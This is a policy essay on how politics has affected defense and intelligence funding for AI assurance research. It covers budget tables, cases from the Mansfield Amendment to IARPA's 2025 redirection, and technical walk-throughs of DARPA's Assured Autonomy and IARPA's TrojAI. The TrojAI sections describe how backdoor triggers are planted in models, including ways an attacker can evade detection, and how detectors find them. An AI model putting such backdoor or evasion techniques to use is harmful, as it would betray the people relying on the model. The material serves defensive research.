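In April 2026 the administration requested $1.5 trillion for national defense. This included $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon, an increase of 44 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon's share included $350 billion in mandatory funding, which would come from a second reconciliation bill instead of the annual appropriation. In the same budget, the administration proposed cutting NSF's funding by 54.7 percent.

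The table shows the Department of War's figures for the accounts that matter most to assurance research. The 2027 column includes mandatory money, and the last two columns compare 2027 with 2026, first excluding and then including 2026 reconciliation money.

| Account ($ million) | 2025 actual | 2026 regular | 2026 with reconciliation | 2027 request | Against 2026 regular | Against 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
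| DARPA | 4,409 | 4,322 | 4,789 | 5,039 | +16.6% | +5.2% |
| Basic research (6.1) | 2,683 | 2,352 | 2,401 | 2,145 | −8.8% | −10.7% |
| Applied research (6.2) | 6,232 | 7,159 | 7,941 | 6,088 | −15.0% | −23.3% |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | 9,750 | 12,090 | 17,476 | 17,444 | +44.3% | −0.2% |
| Operational test and evaluation | 349 | 336 | 336 | 112 | −66.6% | −66.6% |
| All research, development and testing | 143,346 | 144,922 | 210,385 | 343,689 | +137% | +63% |

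The 2027 budget request is the strongest evidence against the second premise. It would cut basic research by $207 million and applied research by $1.072 billion from regular 2026 appropriations, while the total research and testing budget would more than double. Basic research would fall from 1.9 percent of that budget in 2025 to 0.6 percent in 2027. Neither category would receive any of the $124.9 billion in mandatory money for research and testing. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* sets aside $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", about 12 times the request for basic and applied research combined.

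The Army would take most of the cut, losing about $610 million in applied research and $129 million in basic research. According to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request*, the Navy's basic research would lose $71 million and the Air Force's $20 million. Army funding for university research initiatives would also drop from $77.2 million to $63.1 million, and its funding for university and industry research centers from $72.4 million to $53.6 million.

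DARPA is the exception. Its basic research would rise to $387.6 million and its applied research to $2.1 billion, both above their 2026 levels even with the reconciliation money included. The safety of defense funding therefore depends on which part of the Pentagon provides it. A university team with a DARPA contract would probably be unaffected, while a team with an Army grant might lose its funding.

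The request for operational testing is more worrying for assurance. That account would lose two-thirds of its money, a larger share than any other in the table and larger than NSF's. Some of the cut may reflect work moving to other accounts, and Congress may reject it, as it did in 2026 when it gave the testing office more than the President requested. But the account pays for checking whether weapons work, so it is a strange one to cut while spending so much more on new weapons.

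Advocates of defense funding can point to the 2027 budget request, which would cut Pentagon basic research by 9 percent and NSF by 55 percent, enough to end much of what NSF does. On April 30, 2026, a House subcommittee approved $7 billion for NSF, 20 percent less than in the final 2026 law, with every Republican voting for the bill and every Democrat against. McKenzie reported that before the vote, leading Republicans on the committee talked about the importance of investing in science and staying ahead of China. The House committee had proposed the same $7 billion a year earlier, but NSF ended up with $1.75 billion more. Harvard's analysts expected that the final 2027 bill would again need support from both parties to pass the Senate.

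The changes between 2025 and 2026 are less reliable than those between 2026 and 2027. Nearly all of the fall in basic research comes from one $325.9 million entry, "Defense-Wide Resources", that appears only in 2025. Applied research rose by 15 percent according to the Department of War, but fell by 5 percent according to Harvard. The figures probably differ because the department's 2025 column shows what was in each account after transfers, and counts small-business research under management costs. The White House's figures show Pentagon research and development falling by 9 percent in 2025 and NSF's by 3 percent, although Congress had funded both at 2024 levels. The Congressional Research Service couldn't determine why.

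### The harm from cuts that Congress rejects

A proposal to halve an agency's budget may do damage even if Congress rejects it, because researchers have to plan before the vote. According to Harvard, the administration estimated that its 2027 proposal would reduce NSF's awards from 7,400 in fiscal 2025 to 2,900, and the success rate of applications from 19 percent to 8 percent.

Suppose a professor who studies how to verify neural networks depends on NSF funding and must decide this winter whether to take on a doctoral student for five years. If she thinks the cut has a one in four chance of becoming law, her chance of winning a grant falls from 19 percent to about 16 percent. That is a fairly small loss on average, but she must either take the student or not. If she is cautious, she won't, and the student will go elsewhere and won't come back if Congress later restores the money.

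NSF has also faced proposed cuts almost continuously. The President first outlined the 2026 cuts on May 2, 2025, and Congress didn't finish the 2026 science budget until the end of January 2026. The next request, with almost the same cut, arrived on April 3, so NSF applicants had only about two months without such a proposal pending.

It is hard to say how much harm the threat of cuts did. In their NIH study, Tham and colleagues found that late money pushed junior staff out of US employment, but the laboratories they studied actually had a gap in funding, so the study is better evidence about lapses than about threats. NSF has also faced more than threats. The Congressional Research Service warned that reported grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts could affect how agencies spend what Congress gives them, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of proposed cuts from the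 effects of these other disruptions.

Defense researchers went through the same lapse in October 2025, and their 2026 budget became law a few days after NSF's. But those with DARPA contracts faced no large proposed cut, and those who relied on the military services' basic research accounts faced a much smaller one than NSF-funded researchers did. This may be the most practical advantage of defense money for someone choosing where to apply. It depends on how this White House treats NSF, though, and a president with different preferences could remove it.

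### What the public figures leave out

IARPA is missing from all of these comparisons because its budget is classified. Its published programs are some evidence that it is still active, but they don't show how much it spends.

A large part of the Pentagon's research is also secret. The Department of War spent $35.3 billion on classified research and testing programs in 2025, about 25 percent of its research and testing budget. It asked for $58.7 billion for 2027, which would be about 17 percent because the rest of that budget would grow faster. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, a summary from a commercial contracting database, notes that part of the DARPA budget line of that name pays for classified work that public budget documents don't describe. The line received $1.53 billion in regular 2026 appropriations, more than a third of DARPA's budget. The classified work could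 include both assurance research and the systems that need assuring.

Even the public budget lines are little help. None of DARPA's lines has "assurance" in its title, and the agency replaced nearly all of them in 2026. In 2025 it had a $353 million line for "Information & Communications Technology", which could plausibly have included research on reliable AI. The next year that line was gone, and applied research appeared under headings such as "Warfighting Performance" and "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics". The line totals don't show whether an assurance program continued without interruption under one of these headings or ended.

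Budget lines with AI in their names are easier to follow, and they don't show the Pentagon to be the steadier funder. The Army had three for AI and machine learning, one at each early stage of research, totaling $52.0 million in 2025 and $68.2 million in 2026. The 2027 request has no money for any of them. The work may well continue under other names, since it would be odd for the Army to give up on AI now. By contrast, the White House's 2026 request would have cut NSF's budget by more than half but spent $655.2 million on AI there, 3.1 percent more than in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2027 request again lists AI as a priority for NSF but reduces the money for it.

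## When politics has cut or redirected defense and intelligence research

A political decision to end one program, one university's awards or one kind of research may not show up in budget totals. Five cases test whether defense and intelligence research is protected from such decisions. Congress acted in the two older cases, and the executive branch acted alone in the three that began in 2025.

| Case | Who acted | Legal means | Speed | Steadiness that failed |
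|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield Amendment, 1969 | Congress | A section of the defense authorization act | Applied to the fiscal year already under way | The question |
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | Congress | Two appropriations laws | About ten months from public outcry to ban | The research line |
| Minerva, 2025 | Secretary of Defense | Termination of grants | Weeks | Individual awards and the research line |
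| University stop-work orders, 2025 | White House and several agencies | Stop-work orders and terminations | The same day | Individual awards |
| IARPA, 2025–26 | Director of National Intelligence | Internal instruction | Eight months to the first new programs | The research line, for long-term work |

### The Mansfield Amendment and ARPA's computing research

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic Senate majority leader, thought the Pentagon was paying for too much university science that had no military use. His amendment became section 203 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 1970, which President Nixon signed in November 1969. The section barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield wanted civilian agencies, especially NSF, to pay for the rest.

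The Mansfield Amendment ended few projects directly. The Pentagon reviewed its own research and found a military purpose for nearly all of it. In October 1970 Congress relaxed the rule to allow projects that, in the Secretary of Defense's opinion, had a "potential relationship" to a military function.

The effect on computing research at ARPA, as DARPA was then called, was slower and is harder to measure. Since 1962 ARPA's computing office had given MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and a few other institutions broad support for years at a time and mostly let researchers choose their own problems. After 1969 the office had to explain what each project would do for the military. That was easy for the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet, but harder for open-ended AI research. In 1971 the agency began a five-year program on speech understanding with fixed targets, including a vocabulary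 of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon system met the targets in 1976, but the agency let the program end without a successor.

The amendment was only partly to blame for this. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, pressed AI researchers for military applications years after Congress had relaxed the rule, and might have done so anyway. Still, managers who have had to defend every project once are probably more careful about what they propose next. The computing office survived with its best-known project intact, but its researchers had less freedom to choose their questions.

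Some of the displaced work moved to NSF, a civilian agency, which in 1972 took over the materials research laboratories that ARPA had set up at universities. This counts against the argument that defense funding is safer, since Congress was treating NSF as the natural place for research without an obvious military use.

### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a DARPA effort to find signs of terrorist planning by searching very large collections of records, potentially including travel, financial and medical data. DARPA set up an office for it in early 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser who had been at the center of the Iran-Contra scandal. When newspapers drew attention to the project that November, people on the left and right objected to letting the Pentagon search Americans' private records.

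Congress responded within three months. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, led an amendment to the February 2003 spending law that would cut off the project's money unless the administration explained the project in a report. DARPA delivered the report in May and renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. In July senators publicized another of the office's projects, a market in which traders could have bet on events in the Middle East, and Poindexter resigned in August. The defense appropriations act for fiscal 2004, signed on September 30, banned spending on TIA, and Congress closed the office.

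DARPA itself was largely unharmed. Congress let several of the office's programs continue, including research on translating foreign speech and text, on war games and on early detection of biological attacks. The law also allowed the intelligence agencies to use some of the analytical tools against foreigners abroad, under a classified annex.

The journalist Shane Harris later reported that after Congress stopped the public program, some of TIA's surveillance tools moved to a research group at the National Security Agency, a forerunner of IARPA, where they were funded in secret. By his account, research on protecting the privacy of people in the data lost its funding. If he is right, this is troubling for assurance research, because it suggests that research that limits what a tool can do may be easier to drop than the tool itself, since fewer people in the agency are waiting for it.

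TIA is also evidence that a national security purpose does not necessarily protect a program from opposition in both parties. The counterterrorism program began within months of the September 11 attacks, when security spending was about as popular as it has ever been, yet Congress ended it in under two years.

### Minerva and the university stop-work orders

Defense Secretary Robert Gates started the Minerva Research Initiative in 2008 to pay university social scientists for unclassified research on subjects such as extremism, foreign influence and the causes of conflict. In March 2025 the Pentagon announced it was ending its social science research, including Minerva. It canceled 91 studies and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mocked the department's climate change research in a social media post about the cuts.

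The savings came to about 0.02 percent of the Pentagon's 2025 research and testing budget, too little to notice in the department's total. But the cut ended the line of research, along with awards that researchers had already won and were relying on. Congress didn't vote on the decision. Federal grant rules let an agency terminate an award that no longer serves its priorities, if the award's terms allow this, and administrations can change their priorities quickly.

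Minerva's subject matter overlapped somewhat with AI assurance. It had recently invited proposals on the social and cultural implications of artificial intelligence, among other topics. Whether a soldier trusts a classifier too much is a question for social scientists as well as engineers, and a buyer needs to know the answer before fielding the system.

The stop-work orders that followed also affected technical research. A stop-work order pauses a contractor's work while the government decides whether to continue. The standard clause in federal contracts allows a pause of up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. In April 2025 the administration was in dispute with several universities over campus antisemitism, diversity policies and other matters. On April 8 alone, Cornell received more than 75 stop-work orders from the Department of Defense. Cornell said the affected research included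 work on robotics, large-scale information networks, jet engine materials and satellite communications. Northwestern received similar orders, and the administration suspended some of Princeton's awards from defense and civilian agencies.

In May the Pentagon also terminated awards at Harvard, including a DARPA project of about $12 million on emerging biological threats. Court records from Harvard's lawsuit show that an official asked to keep the project because Harvard's team was the program's best performer and losing its work would harm national security, but the department terminated it anyway. This may be the strongest counterexample to the argument that missions protect research, because the people running the program said they needed the work and were overruled for reasons unrelated to it.

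Most of this money eventually came back, though not through Congress:

- A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the government had acted illegally in cutting off Harvard's research funding. The government appealed.
- Cornell reached a settlement in November 2025, seven months after the orders. It agreed to pay the government $30 million and to invest another $30 million in agricultural research.
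- Northwestern settled later that month for $75 million.
- Another federal judge ordered the government to restore certain Pentagon grants to University of California researchers while their lawsuit continued. The order didn't help social scientists at other universities.

Seven months is a long time for a research group. The stop-work orders may have been worse than the late NIH grants that Tham and colleagues studied, because researchers could not know whether the money would return. A university can use its own funds to keep people employed, as Cornell and Northwestern did for a time, but few could do this for long.

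Civilian awards were probably more likely than defense awards to be canceled in 2025. NSF terminated well over a thousand grants that spring, many because they concerned diversity or misinformation, and NIH also canceled a large number. But the administration used much the same powers against both kinds of award, and a university's dispute with the White House could halt its Pentagon and civilian awards together. Holding several grants therefore does little to protect a laboratory's staff if one such dispute can stop all of the grants.

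### IARPA under ODNI 2.0

On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced ODNI 2.0, a plan to reorganize and shrink IARPA's parent office. Tucker and Madhani (2025), in *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office*, connect the plan to the administration's wider effort to rethink how it assesses foreign threats to American elections, a subject on which Trump had long disagreed with the intelligence agencies. Gabbard also accused parts of the office of pursuing partisan goals.

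She changed IARPA's job without making that accusation against it. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, she directed IARPA to pay for solutions to the intelligence agencies' near-term problems, "rather than investing in long-term concepts" that might not prove relevant. This was a large change, because IARPA's purpose had been to sponsor risky research. It discourages programs like MICrONS, which IARPA began in 2016 to map the wiring of a small piece of mouse brain, partly in the hope of improving machine learning. The researchers published the finished map in April 2025, nine years later.

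#### Staff and money

The official figures for the cuts to ODNI, the parent office, differ. In her press release, Gabbard promised a reduction of more than 40 percent by the end of September 2025, while the fact sheet put it at nearly 50 percent. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025) used employee numbers to calculate a cut of about 35 percent. ODNI had just under 2,000 staff when Trump took office and about 1,500 by mid-August, and Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that it would have about 1,300 after the reorganization.

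ODNI also expected to save more than $700 million a year. Its fact sheet attributes $86 million of this to particular units:

| Unit | Expected yearly saving ($ million) |
|---|---|
| National Intelligence University | 40 |
| National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center | 29 |
| Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | 10 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | 7 |

Staff cuts can explain only part of the remaining savings. Even at a generous guess of $250,000 a year per job, cutting 700 jobs would save ODNI $175 million, leaving more than $400 million to come from elsewhere. Some of that could come from research contracts, which an agency can end without dismissing anyone, but it could also come from buildings, computer systems and other contractors. There is no savings figure for IARPA, and because its budget is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it lost money. ODNI also hasn't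 published a separate count of IARPA's staff.

The parent office remained unsettled in 2026. In May, Gabbard announced her resignation because of her husband's cancer (Axios, *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence*, 2026). Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator with no national security background, became acting director on June 19. He removed about 50 people in less than a week, according to DiMolfetta's *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (2026). By late July the office had little more than half the staff it had when Trump returned to the presidency, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026).

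Jay Clayton, who took over in August, has reversed some of this. He has stopped several of his predecessors' projects and is trying to return the office to its traditional work, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, which summarizes New York Times reporting. In November he was asking some former employees to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), which relays an NBC News report. Neither account mentions IARPA. Clayton could withdraw Gabbard's instruction as easily as she gave it, which would help long-term research but also confirm how little protection it has.

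#### What IARPA now pays for

IARPA's announcements show the change in direction more clearly than any budget figure. In October 2024 the agency asked for proposals on solar-powered systems with much higher power density. On August 12, 2025, eight days before Gabbard's announcement, it asked for proposals on new kinds of radio waveform. Russell Miller became director in December 2025, according to IARPA's *Leadership* page. The agency's next programs, presented to more than 550 people in January 2026, followed the new instruction.

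Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, describes the programs that IARPA opened in April:

- ARCADE would build an AI assistant that reads technical documents and helps engineers choose components and design circuits.
- COSMIC would combine commercial satellite data with public location information, and build an AI agent to answer intelligence questions from it.
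- DECIPHER would detect slang, jargon and coded language, and track how their meanings change.
- LocUS would work out where someone filmed a video from its sounds and images.
- MOVES would use video to assess people's neurological conditions from a distance.

None of the descriptions makes AI assurance the aim, although several of the systems would badly need it. An analyst who asks the COSMIC agent whether a country is moving missiles needs to know how often it is wrong, and a system that diagnoses people from video could make errors that nobody discovers. IARPA may well test for this inside each program, as it has traditionally done, but its earlier approach was closer to studying how to test such systems in general. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IARPA Director*, Rick Muller, Miller's predecessor, emphasized research on uses of AI where lives could be at stake, citing BENGAL and TrojAI,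 a program on detecting hidden behavior in AI models.

IARPA also changed the form of its funding and will pay for the five programs through "other transaction" agreements, which are meant for prototypes and avoid many of the normal procurement rules. According to Smith, a project can qualify if a nonprofit research institution or a company new to defense work has a significant role in it, so universities can still take part. But these agreements are better suited to building something than to finding out why a method fails.

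In July 2026 IARPA also opened a "Solutions Marketplace", where companies submit technology for review and intelligence agencies can choose from the offers that pass. *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the agency's acting deputy director on the need for a simpler route for private innovation. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) reports that cyber and AI security is a special focus. IARPA is therefore still interested in AI security, but it is using the marketplace to find existing solutions. This is sensible for problems that someone has already solved, but it doesn't help with unsolved ones.

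Older commitments may have survived. BENGAL was already one of IARPA's programs when Muller was director, and ODNI didn't cancel it in its fact sheet, even though the program's full name contains the word "bias", which this administration tends to dislike. So a researcher with an existing IARPA award may have noticed little change. Losses are more likely when a program like BENGAL ends and a manager has to propose a follow-on program to a director who wants results sooner.

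### What Congress has done about intelligence research

Congress didn't resist the shrinking of ODNI. In June 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill to cap the office's full-time staff at 650, half the number Gabbard planned to keep. In a statement from his Senate office, he called ODNI overstaffed and bureaucratic. That December, Congress passed a title on intelligence "efficiency and effectiveness" that included changes to the director's responsibilities (U.S. Congress, 2025). Congress rejected most of the President's cuts to NSF, but important members wanted a smaller ODNI before the administration did.

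The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee sent to the full Senate in May 2026, would abolish the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit within 90 days of becoming law. Congress had written that unit into the National Security Act, so the proposal is a reason to doubt Kraprayoon's hope that putting a program in law will keep it alive. A statute makes it harder for an agency head to end a program, but the next Congress can repeal it.

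The same bill supports AI assurance. It calls for research on how AI could contribute to a conflict escalating without either side intending it, and on how adversaries' AI systems might interact with American ones. It would require the intelligence agencies' chief AI officers to review their testing methods and benchmarks to keep them adequate for the systems they test. Before an agency adopts a new kind of AI, the Director of National Intelligence would have to tell Congress what tests the AI still needs and whether there is money for them.

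The most useful provision for outside researchers would require the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to offer companies and academics a subsidized facility for AI security research. They could test commercial models there before release if the developers agreed. The center could restrict publication only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. Academic groups that can't afford to run the largest models would gain a lot from this.

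These provisions may not work well. The bill directs the center to rely as much as possible on computing resources created under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Some of those resources survived the revocation, notably a pilot program at NSF, so the intelligence agencies' facility could depend on a civilian agency whose budget the White House wants to halve. The bill would also have the National Intelligence Council analyze how advanced AI models might cause errors in choosing military targets, but about 20 of the council's staff had left or lost their positions by July 2026, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

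The bill's table of contents doesn't mention IARPA, and none of the section titles suggests restoring the agency's freedom to pursue long-term research. The senators appear to want more assurance work from the intelligence agencies, but they would give most of it to officials who run or review AI systems and to the NSA. The work could continue but move away from the organization best suited to its harder problems.

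### Whether politics has spared technical assurance

None of these decisions singled out AI assurance. Congress objected to TIA over surveillance, and Pentagon leaders ended Minerva because they disliked social science. The administration stopped work at Cornell and Harvard over disputes with the universities. Someone who wants to study neural network verification could reasonably conclude that the subject is too technical to attract much political anger, and that a DARPA contract remains a fairly safe source of funding. ODNI announced no cut to BENGAL in its fact sheet, which fits this view.

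Being technical seems to protect a subject from the kind of attack that ended Minerva. It didn't protect roboticists at Cornell, because the administration chose its targets by institution, with little attention to each project's subject. It also wouldn't have helped against the 15 percent limit on overhead payments that Hegseth ordered for universities in May 2025. Overhead pays for buildings, equipment and administration, so the limit would have hit engineering departments at least as hard as others. A federal court blocked the limit, as courts did with similar limits at civilian agencies.

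Assurance may also provoke political anger. It includes testing whether a system treats some people worse than others or makes false statements about public affairs, and both subjects already divide the parties. Researchers can describe this work as reliability testing, as Rosenblatt would probably advise, but a hostile official can still read the full grant and see what it funds.

The Mansfield Amendment and Gabbard's instruction are the more important precedents for assurance, even though neither arose from hostility to assurance. Both favored research with a visible and fairly immediate use. Suppose a team proposes a six-year study of when a mathematical guarantee about a neural network still holds after the network is retrained. Either rule would require the team to name a mission that needs the answer, and Gabbard's would also require it to explain why the mission can wait. A team offering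 a tool that detects corrupted training data by next spring would not have this difficulty. An agency could move all its money from the first team to the second without cutting its assurance budget, because both teams do assurance research.

It may also matter that the recent decisions were made by agency officials rather than Congress. Mansfield and Wyden needed majorities in both houses and a president's signature, while in 2025 the Pentagon and ODNI needed only their own officials. The universities that recovered their money did so through courts or settlements. The argument for defense funders relies on both parties voting for defense budgets, which they did in 2025 and 2026. Those votes determined how much money the agencies had, but they didn't stop officials from canceling awards or changing what the research was for.

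## What two long programs produced: Assured Autonomy and TrojAI

Assured Autonomy and TrojAI each had several years of funding without interruptions of this kind, so they give a fair idea of what defense and intelligence agencies can buy when politics doesn't interfere. In 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a program to produce evidence that vehicles steered partly by neural networks would behave safely. In 2019, IARPA announced TrojAI, a program to find hidden triggers in AI models that someone else had trained. Both programs have ended, so we can also ask whether anyone continued the work.

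### Continual assurance, step by step

Safety standards for vehicles mostly assume that a human operator is involved and that the machine stops changing once it enters service. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* explains why neither assumption holds for a learning-enabled component, a part whose behavior comes from data. The program aimed for "continual assurance", in which engineers would make a provisional case for safety when they designed the machine, then keep monitoring and updating it while the machine was in use.

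Suppose an unmanned aircraft steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network looks at camera images and estimates how far the aircraft is from the painted centerline, and a conventional controller turns the wheel. (The distances and counts in this example are invented.)

The engineers first write a contract for each component, which states what it must guarantee and under what assumptions. The network's contract might be that in daylight, with a clean lens, its estimate is within half a meter of the truth. The controller's contract might be that if the estimate is within half a meter, the aircraft stays within two meters of the line. If there are three meters of pavement on each side, the two contracts together prove that the aircraft stays on the pavement. The engineers can check each component separately instead of analyzing the whole aircraft at once. Collins Aerospace, which worked on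 this with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, wrote such contracts for both learned and conventional components.

The next step is to verify that the learned part keeps its contract. Testing can only sample images, so the engineers try to prove something about every image in a defined set. They take a known image x and prove that no small change to it can move the network's output f far:

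if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Here ε limits how much the image may change, and δ limits how much the estimate may change. Such proofs take a lot of computing. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* sets a target of checking networks on the scale of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, in less than an hour. The proofs also cover only small changes to known pictures. Nobody can write down the set of all possible pictures of a taxiway, so the proofs give no guarantee for a taxiway under snow.

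A run-time monitor covers some of this gap by checking whether each new image resembles the training data. Vanderbilt's monitors mostly use a statistical method called inductive conformal prediction. Suppose the engineers set aside 1,000 ordinary images and give each a score for how unusual it is. When a new image arrives, the monitor scores it in the same way and computes

p = (number of set-aside images at least as unusual + 1) / (1,000 + 1)

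If only five of the 1,000 are at least as unusual, p is about 0.006, and the input is probably unlike anything in the network's training data. The monitor then switches control to a simple fallback that engineers can fully verify, such as braking to a stop. Braking works well on a taxiway, where a stationary aircraft is usually safe, but an aircraft in flight would need a more complicated fallback.

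Finally, the engineers assemble an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. The claim that the aircraft stays on the pavement would depend on the two contracts, the proof about the network, and tests of the monitor. If the monitor keeps raising alarms at dusk, the assumption about daylight has failed, and the engineers must retrain the network or forbid taxiing at dusk. Collins and its partners wanted a computer to be able to check these cases, and wanted the cases to cover behavior in use as well as the original design.

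### The taxiing aircraft and two other vehicles

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the demonstrations on real vehicles that ended the program's first phase, 18 months of research. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on an aircraft much like the one above. They tested their software in a flight simulator and then on a small aircraft, which had to follow the centerline and avoid obstacles.

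During the live exercise, the software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the researchers added noise to the camera feed or obscured it, the monitor detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. In another demonstration, Collins simulated a defect in a learned component, and the monitor intervened in time.

DARPA described these results without giving the number of runs, how often the monitor missed a problem, or how often it stopped the aircraft for no reason. Vanderbilt lists both kinds of error among its measures of success. False alarms matter as well as missed problems, because an aircraft that constantly stops for no reason is useless even if it is safe. The demonstration is good evidence that the components can work together on a real aircraft against hazards the testers chose, but it shows little about how reliable the aircraft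 would be on a busy airfield. Sandeep Neema, the program manager, said at the time that the technology needed important further work before anyone could deploy it.

On land, HRL Laboratories worked with the Army on a small off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR. The software searched for situations in which the AI would behave dangerously, and the researchers then confirmed the danger in simulation. On the vehicle itself, a component with proven mathematical properties sorted laser readings into ground and obstacles, which is close to the program's original aim.

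In the undersea demonstration, Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a vehicle that inspects structures on the seabed. DARPA mostly reported gains in performance. The vehicle needed less time, energy and instruction, and could do in one mission what would usually take several. The Navy would surely welcome these gains, but they don't show that the vehicle was any safer. If assurance programs tend to shift their focus toward performance, that weakens the fourth premise of the argument for defense funding, which is that the work helps AI safety outside the military. Here, though, it happened in only one of the three demonstrations.

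In other respects, the program supports that premise. DARPA wanted the tools publicly available for commercial as well as defense use, and set up a website for them. Collins points out that civil aviation rules require engineers to specify and verify a component's behavior completely before anyone flies it, which is very hard to do for a neural network. A method that let the Pentagon do this would also be useful to airlines.

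### How TrojAI tested its researchers

TrojAI has a much better record of measured results. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, its program manager, Kristopher Reese, gave an example of a Trojan. An attacker trains a model to read a stop sign as a yield sign whenever a yellow sticky note is on it. Without the note, the model works normally.

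The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how IARPA made this into a contest. The researchers had to act as a buyer who receives a finished model and can't see its training data. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, SRI International and Peraton led the four research teams, which included many university groups. NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories did the testing. The program had as many testing organizations as lead research organizations, which fits IARPA's habit of spending heavily on checking other people's claims.

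The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans. For each round, they usually divided the models into three sets. They published the first set so that the teams could develop their detectors, and kept the other two secret. Each team sent its detector to NIST as a self-contained software package, and NIST ran it on the second set, on a machine without internet access. NIST posted the score on a public leaderboard and sent the team any relevant logs and plots.

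Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so a team could have tuned its detector to the secret models by trial and error. The third set was meant to catch this. In one image round, the testers found that detectors often did better on the published models than on the secret ones, but not noticeably better on the second set than on the third. The teams had overfitted somewhat to the published models, but not to the second set.

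The leaderboard was open to outsiders, though Reese and colleagues say participation was lower than they had hoped. The first scoring rule penalized confident wrong answers so heavily that teams spent time adjusting their stated probabilities instead of improving detection, so the program later had to switch to AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

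### Two ways to find a hidden trigger

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In weight analysis, researchers look for signs of tampering in those numbers without running the model. The last layer of the sign classifier has a row of weights for each label. The "yield" row has to respond to yield signs and also to any stop sign with a sticky note. If the attacker makes the trigger work on every kind of sign, that row has to respond to a far wider range of inputs than the others, and its weights tend to add up to an unusually large number. A group at the University of California, San Diego found that a standard statistical test for outliers could often pick out such a row.

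Most weight-analysis teams computed many statistics for each layer, such as averages, extremes and singular values (which describe the structure of a matrix), and then trained an ordinary classifier to separate clean models from poisoned ones. This method is fast, and one such detector processed a whole round of malware classifiers in about ten minutes. But it needs many example models already known to be clean or poisoned, and it gives the buyer only a probability that a model is poisoned, without identifying a trigger, such as a sticky note, that can be shown to change the model's answer.

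An attacker can also reorder a network's neurons without changing its behavior, which makes simple comparisons between models unreliable. One remedy is to sort the weights by size before comparing them. On a set of small digit-recognition networks from another competition, sorting raised a detector's AUC from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87.

Trigger inversion works backward from the model's behavior. The researcher starts with clean pictures of stop signs and looks for a small patch that makes the model label all of them "yield". The software repeatedly adjusts the patch in the way that pushes the model's answer furthest toward "yield", with a penalty for large patches. It then does the same for the other labels. A large enough patch will fool almost any classifier, but if a tiny patch is enough for one label and the others need much larger ones, the researcher has reason to suspect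 a trojan.

This method produces a candidate trigger that the buyer can test, but it takes far more computing because it must run the model many times. Purdue University's version, K-Arm, concentrated on the labels that looked most promising, which cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier methods that searched every label.

### Detection scores by round

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in the first 19 rounds. A dash means their chapter on the method has no score for that round.

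| Round | Date | What the models did | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | June 2020 – Feb. 2021 | Classify images | – | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 |
| 5–6 | March – April 2021 | Judge the sentiment of text | – | 0.95, 0.94 |
| 7 | May 2021 | Find names in text | – | 0.92 |
| 8 | Sept. 2021 | Answer questions | – | 0.92 |
| 9 | Jan. 2022 | Several language tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
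| 10 | Aug. 2022 | Find objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Sept. 2022 | Classify images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12 | Dec. 2022 | Detect malicious PDFs | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Feb. 2023 | Find objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | July 2023 | Navigate a simple game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Aug. 2023 | Answer questions | 0.97 | – |
| 16 | Aug. 2023 | Navigate a varied game | 0.95 | 1.00 |
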